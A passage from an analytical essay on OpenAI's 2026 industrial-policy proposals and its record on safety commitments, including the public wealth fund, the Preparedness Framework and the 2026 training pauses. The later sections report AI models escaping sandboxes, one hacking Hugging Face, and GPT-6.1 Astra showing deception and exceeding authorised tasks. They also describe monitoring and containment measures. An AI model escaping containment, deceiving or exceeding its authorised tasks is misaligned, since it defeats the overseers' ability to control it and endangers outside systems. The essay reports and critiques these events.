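OpenAI also wants safety nets that expand automatically. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* describes cash, training and wage insurance that would start once disruption from AI passes a set threshold. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. According to Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*, the government would track public measures such as unemployment and job losses by region or industry. Congress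 would then not have to pass a law in the middle of a crisis. But much depends on the threshold, because if it is too high, the help would never start.

Nine of the twenty ideas concern accountability and dangerous AI. OpenAI wants governments to prepare for a time when a few highly capable models must be audited before and after release. Companies would report failures, misuse and near-misses to the authorities. Governments and developers would plan how to contain a dangerous or uncontrolled system, and AI institutes in different countries would share information about risks. These proposals go well beyond the voluntary testing of January 2025.

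### The public wealth fund

The public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and its returns could go directly to citizens. It resembles the American Equity Fund from Altman's 2021 essay. According to The Decoder, the paper leaves it to policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund. A more definite version came up that summer in talks with the Trump administration.

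| | American Equity Fund, 2021 | Public wealth fund, April 2026 | Proposal in talks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Large companies and owners of private land | Undecided | Leading American AI companies |
| How much | 2.5% of value every year | Undecided | 5% of shares, once |
| Who receives | Every citizen over 18 | Every citizen | The public, perhaps through yearly dividends |

The idea of a donation apparently predated the paper. OpenAI and White House officials had discussed a donation of 1% to 5% of the company's shares for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. News of talks broke in early June 2026, when Chen (2026) wrote in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* that the details were not final. Stan added that no legal mechanism for such a deal existed, though Trump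 had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM.

By 2 July, OpenAI was proposing that leading AI companies put 5% of their shares into a government fund. OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks with the Trump administration were still preliminary, Congress would probably have to pass a law, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported the idea. Altman argued that a public stake is the best way to share the upside of AI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

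OpenAI's 5% would be a large gift, but it would pay each person little. Divided among the 250 million adults in Altman's 2021 calculation, it is worth about $170 each. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each adult would get about $7 a year, compared with the $13,500 Altman once had in mind. To pay everyone $1,000 a year on the same terms, the companies that gave 5% would together have to be worth $125 trillion. In 2021 Altman put the value of all American companies at $50 trillion. The difference comes mostly from the rate, because a single gift of 5% is about what his earlier tax would have taken in two years.

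Senator Bernie Sanders wanted ten times as much, and on 18 June he introduced a bill to give Americans half of the biggest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). He argues that AI is built on the knowledge of millions of people, who should share the profits and be able to "stop what's bad". *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from his office, cites OpenAI's own fund proposal in support. But a half share could give the public control over what these companies build, while a 5% share would give it some of the money and very little influence over those decisions.

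Prospect, a British magazine, objects that the state might end up owning part of companies that are expensive to run and earn far less than they spend. That would be a strong reason not to buy the shares, but a weaker one to refuse them as a gift. A conflict of interest seems more serious, because a government that owns part of OpenAI loses money when it delays a product for safety reasons. NBC Palm Springs reports that the White House had just asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, while safety and security reviews were slowing releases. With a 5% stake, such a loss would be modest, but it might still matter to politicians who had promised voters a dividend.

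### Objections to the April paper

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* praises the April paper as more visionary and comprehensive than anything policymakers had produced. Others doubted that OpenAI intended to do much about its proposals. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calling the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He argued that changes this large are politically difficult and will not happen by themselves, so a company that only lists them will end up with no regulation at all. He would have preferred the AI industry to spend its lobbying money promoting the ideas.

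The best evidence for Leicht's suspicion is that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that opposed the congressional candidate Alex Bores. Bores had written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety and transparency law. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for such laws, told Goldman that the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and had good ideas on audits and incident reports. He hoped the company would now stop attacking politicians who push the policies it endorses.

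Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, makes a similar complaint about California. A 2024 bill there, SB 1047, included outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it, and he did. Salvaggio also thinks much of OpenAI's paper is advertising, because OpenAI wants governments to treat access to AI as essential infrastructure and to help workers start businesses with it. Those policies would bring the company customers at public expense, but that does not make them bad ideas, and the same paper proposes higher taxes on companies like OpenAI.

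OpenAI called the paper a starting point, which is a reasonable answer to complaints that it lacks detail. It also offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models, and had received more than 400 responses by 9 June. Salvaggio himself suggests a sympathetic reading of OpenAI's opposition in California, that it objected to a state making these rules or to the details. This fits the Blueprint, which asked for national rules. It would be more convincing if OpenAI campaigned for a federal version as hard as it campaigned against the Californian one.

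In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026), Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates and broad tax bases, reject special AI taxes. They point out that the shares of income going to workers and owners stayed roughly stable through a century of labour-saving machines. They argue that a tax on AI use would penalise firms for adopting a useful technology, and that existing taxes will collect more anyway if profits and share prices rise. This is a good argument against taxing automated labour, but it does not apply to higher taxes on capital gains or on all corporate income, which OpenAI also suggested and which are not specific to AI. The stability of income shares is also reassuring only if AI resembles earlier machines, which Altman disputes.

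Bunn and Muresiano are more persuasive about aid for workers. The United States already has a programme for people who lose their jobs because of trade, but few eligible workers use it, mainly because it is hard to prove that trade caused a particular layoff. It would also be hard to prove that AI caused one. Bunn and Muresiano would rather improve ordinary unemployment insurance, which helps people whatever the cause of the layoff. OpenAI's automatic safety net could also avoid the problem if it paid everyone who lost a job in a region or industry that passed the threshold.

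### Autumn 2026

OpenAI continued the discussion on a new blog, Intelligence Age. In the opening post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published on 20 August, Ball (2026) asks "how should free society be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency". OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* page lists two more essays from October, "The eternal complement" and "The future of the firm". Ball writes that posts will generally give their writers' views, so they do not commit the company to any policy.

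The case for new safety nets depends partly on whether AI is already putting people out of work. In its October 2025 workforce plan, OpenAI (2025) argued that new kinds of jobs have always emerged when technology automated old tasks, and linked to a Stanford study of young workers. In August 2026, the same researchers reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

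Evidence from other countries is weaker. The Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

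If AI has hurt anyone's job prospects so far, it has probably hurt those of people starting their careers. Neither OpenAI's safety net nor the Tax Foundation's alternative would do much for them. A fall in hiring within one age group may barely change the unemployment rate of a region or industry, so an automatic trigger might never go off. Unemployment insurance in the United States generally requires recent earnings, which a graduate who cannot find a first job does not have.

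## 2018 to 2026: what OpenAI promised on safety and what it did

OpenAI made its first safety promises two years before it had a product to sell. Its 2026 proposals on audits, incident reports and runaway systems followed several earlier commitments, some of which had not lasted.

### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

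OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. Doing so would have required judging the rival's values as well as its chances of building AGI, and OpenAI never explained how it would do that. It also did not plan for a race in which several companies were about equally close to AGI, which is the situation it now faces.

For a while OpenAI presented its promise to stop competing as a safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, February 2023) mentions it together with a cap on shareholders' returns, which would give the company less reason to release something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Six months later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company that did not include the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

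Altman does not mention the Charter there, so he neither repeats the promise nor explains its absence. The omission fits badly with his pledge in the same text to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not say what would trigger one or offer to stop competing.

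He has an argument that could justify the change. In a blog post from the same month, quoted by Euronews, he compares AGI to a "ring of power" and concludes that nobody should have the ring. In 2018 OpenAI was more worried about a race to build AGI than about one group winning it. If the main danger is instead that one group controls AGI, helping the leading project finish first makes things worse.

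Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. This matters less, because the Charter's one-sentence mission did not contain the word either.

### Licences, limits and a fifth of the compute

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke licences if necessary. Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading projects could agree to limit how much more capable the best models become each year. An international authority like the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their use. Developers of weaker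 models would need no licence.

Altman and his colleagues gave two reasons for building superintelligence despite the danger. They expected astonishing economic growth, and they thought stopping everyone from building it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. Nobody has created the authority they described.

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a lot of compute. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

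The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of OpenAI's compute "to date", not of the compute it would add later. If OpenAI's compute has tripled every year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for its spending, a fifth of the 2023 total would be about 7% of the total after one year and 0.25% after four.

Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team did not get even that, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

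### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's most detailed commitment is its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models and deciding what safeguards they need. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. The revision covers three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

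| Area | High capability | Critical capability |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps experts create dangerous new threats, or makes a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

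A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, because it could do damage before release. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the tests and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

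This makes some sense, because strict limits on OpenAI's model protect fewer people if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's. But if every company adopted the same rule, one careless developer could weaken safeguards across the industry. The rule also reverses the thinking behind the 2018 Charter, under which a careful rival's success would have been a reason for OpenAI to stop competing. By 2025, OpenAI could loosen its own safeguards because a careless rival had released a model.

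### Altman's view of regulation

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman at a Commerce Committee hearing how harmful it would be to require advance government approval for AI. Altman, who had called for AI licensing two years earlier, said it would be "disastrous". He wanted one light federal framework and said he could not see how companies would comply with 50 sets of state rules, a concern also behind the January Blueprint.

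These positions are hard to reconcile. Altman had always wanted to exempt weaker models, so he could have opposed broad approval rules while still asking for licences for the most powerful models. Instead he argued that the United States could not risk slowing down.

OpenAI moved back toward supporting regulation in 2026. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules for the few companies that build the most capable models, with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also endorsed four California bills and wrote that OpenAI had not supported some of them before, but had reconsidered after a recent jump in capabilities.

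Lehane wants governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he does not ask for licences, as Altman did in 2023. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a regulator that could block a model's release, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Altman's licensing agency would have had much the same power.

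### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's new urgency was partly due to its own models. During internal cybersecurity tests in the summer, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety.

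According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and began rewriting its safety rules. As recently as May, OpenAI (2026) had described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The slowdown delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, with monitoring of its full chain of reasoning and a required alignment test before wider internal use. That month, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

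OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety rules can lead it to act against its commercial interests, because it held back a leading product while competing with other developers. But OpenAI ran the tests and set the standard itself, so it could have chosen to release the model anyway.

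OpenAI has since described its safeguards in more detail. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for these to be safety cases like those used in aviation, which give a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough.

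On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided safety work into three stages. During research, models stay in sandboxes. Before staff use a model, the company tests its alignment, and at public release it adds protections against misuse. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that training takes place offline, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. These measures respond directly to the summer's escapes. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

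By early October, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, called this a "breach of trust", and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and he said that talking to METR was his job (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

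Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to protect information and still frighten its remaining staff. The three researchers say they fear that communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. This would matter a lot at OpenAI, because decisions to release models depend on employees being willing to report bad results.

In late September Brockman had also signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies.

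### Accepting some harm and limiting superintelligence

Altman has described the balance between growth and safety in several ways. In February 2025, in *Three Observations*, he expected some unpopular limits for safety, but wanted to lean toward individual empowerment as AGI approached. He thought the other likely path was authoritarian governments using AI to control their people. That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he put alignment first and wide distribution second. In April 2026, he wrote that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience.

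His most quoted remark came in October 2026, when a Politico interviewer asked how his view of AI rules differed from Anthropic's. He answered that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. He argued that severely restricting access could prevent nearly all hacks, scams and other misuse, but would shut people out of power over their own future. He wanted to accept limited risks that people understand, but to refuse catastrophic ones.

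That line is hard to draw in practice. Altman listed "major hacks" among the things he would not give up access to prevent, but a large enough hack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which the Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman addressed the catastrophic risks in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future. This is stricter than the 2023 idea of limiting yearly growth, which would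 let AI reach any level eventually. A limit relative to people could stop AI from advancing for as long as people and safeguards failed to keep up.

OpenAI suggests tracking progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. But perplexity alone cannot show how far a model is ahead of people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even fairly small models of the time predicted text better than people did. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more useful.

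Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal for an adjustable limit a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism has some merit, because OpenAI doesn't set an initial limit, name an inspector or specify a penalty. An adjustable limit could still work if someone other than the company decided when to raise it, but the proposal doesn't say who would decide.

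Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, jokes that somebody ought to do something about Altman's worry. OpenAI says that a company that slows down alone falls behind, and that its own September pause had "a real competitive cost". Altman had already discussed a coordinated pause with staff that month, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for a long pause but less so for a short one. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic announced that it was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for anyone else.

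Altman explained his reasons on the investment firm a16z's podcast on 6 December. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that he wanted limits on "how fast and how far" it may go. He was as hopeful about growth as ever, and expected AI to be "massively deflationary" and to improve people's lives even if measured GDP fell.

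The October and December remarks are consistent. In October he was defending public access to AI despite misuse, and he had already ruled out catastrophic risks. In December he was talking about how fast AI should improve itself, which is mainly a question for the companies.

Altman has changed his mind about speed, however. In 2025 he told senators that slowing down was in nobody's interest, and he wrote warmly about AI speeding up its own development. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called himself a natural accelerationist and described his support for a cap as a regretful conclusion. He had suggested a cap in 2023 and returned to the idea after OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes.

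### Whether the essays take alignment for granted

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in his 2025 post *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman's plan for safety amounted to "solve the alignment problem". He wrote that Altman gave no method for doing this and left the remaining difficulties to society. He also disputed Altman's expectation that people will adapt to almost anything, since people can't adapt to something that kills them.

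He also found a conflict between the two steps. Altman wants AI to pursue what people collectively want over the long term, but also wants individual users to have a lot of freedom. Someone has to decide what happens when a user wants something the rest of society does not, and Altman says only that society should set broad bounds.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Altman's example of social media feeds gave the wrong impression of the problem. Companies can choose bad goals for their feeds, but Lifland worries most that developers will not be able to reliably give a superintelligence any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, answered that Altman was wildly optimistic but had described the right target.

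Mowshowitz is right about the essay, in which Altman dates robots and new scientific insights to particular years but gives no date for solving alignment. The same criticism would be unfair to some of the other things he has signed. In 2023 he called the safety of superintelligence an open research question, and OpenAI has since stopped training runs over it. The November proposal goes beyond alignment. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its warning that a perfectly aligned AI might still be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The economic forecasts do not yet account for this. If developers hold superintelligence back until people can control it, the abundance that depends on it will also come later.

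OpenAI's main reply to critics like Mowshowitz is gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. Altman argues in *Our principles* that society has to deal with, understand and integrate each new level of AI before the next, because society and technology change together and that takes time. OpenAI adopted this approach after hesitating to release GPT-2 in 2019 over a worry Altman now considers misplaced. He adds that OpenAI must also make its systems safe, not just release them gradually.

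Gradual release works well for problems that appear in ordinary use and that people can fix afterwards, such as scams, where banks and users can learn from the first cases. It helps much less with a model that breaks out during testing, as happened at Hugging Face, because the public has not seen that model yet. It also requires time between releases. OpenAI planned to release three versions of Astra in about three months, which hardly gives schools or courts time to adapt.

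Altman seems to accept part of this. On the a16z podcast, the hosts asked him about Amodei's idea that companies should release a model to the public before using it to develop the next one. In 凤凰网's translation, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), Altman says that public use helps people learn what models can do, but that common limits matter more.

### Where growth and safety compete

Safety and growth conflict most obviously over release dates, because nobody benefits from a model that stays in the laboratory. But postponing the gains may be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of a catastrophe that could destroy them. Suppose that superintelligence would bring fifty years of abundance. A one-year delay would lose a fiftieth of that, so it is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about two percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny will reject the delay,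 but someone who shares Altman's doubts about recursive self-improvement could easily accept it.

Safety work also competes with customers for compute. Chips that run alignment experiments or monitor other models cannot serve customers, and in September demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The same shortage means that a training pause costs OpenAI less than it appears to, because the company can use some of the idle chips for paying customers. This does not mean that OpenAI paused for commercial reasons, but it makes the pauses weaker evidence of what the company would give up for safety.

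Regulation slows growth less than Altman suggested in 2025, at least if it applies only to the most capable models. Businesses and households have barely begun to use what existing models can do, and those models keep getting cheaper. Most of the growth from using them would still happen if no better model came out for a year. Rules that made it hard for a hospital or a small firm to use AI at all would reduce growth far more.

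In other ways, growth depends on safety. Lehane argues that people and institutions will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that safety allows progress to go further. Altman said on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, that his field had not done a great job of explaining why the possible downside is worth it.

The economic case also depends on AI that can work without constant supervision. If checking an agent's work takes a person 30% of the time the task originally took, the agent can save at most 70% of the labour, however fast or cheap it becomes. An agent that deceives its users or goes beyond its authorised tasks needs more checking. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly had both faults, which would have made it less useful for work as well as more dangerous.
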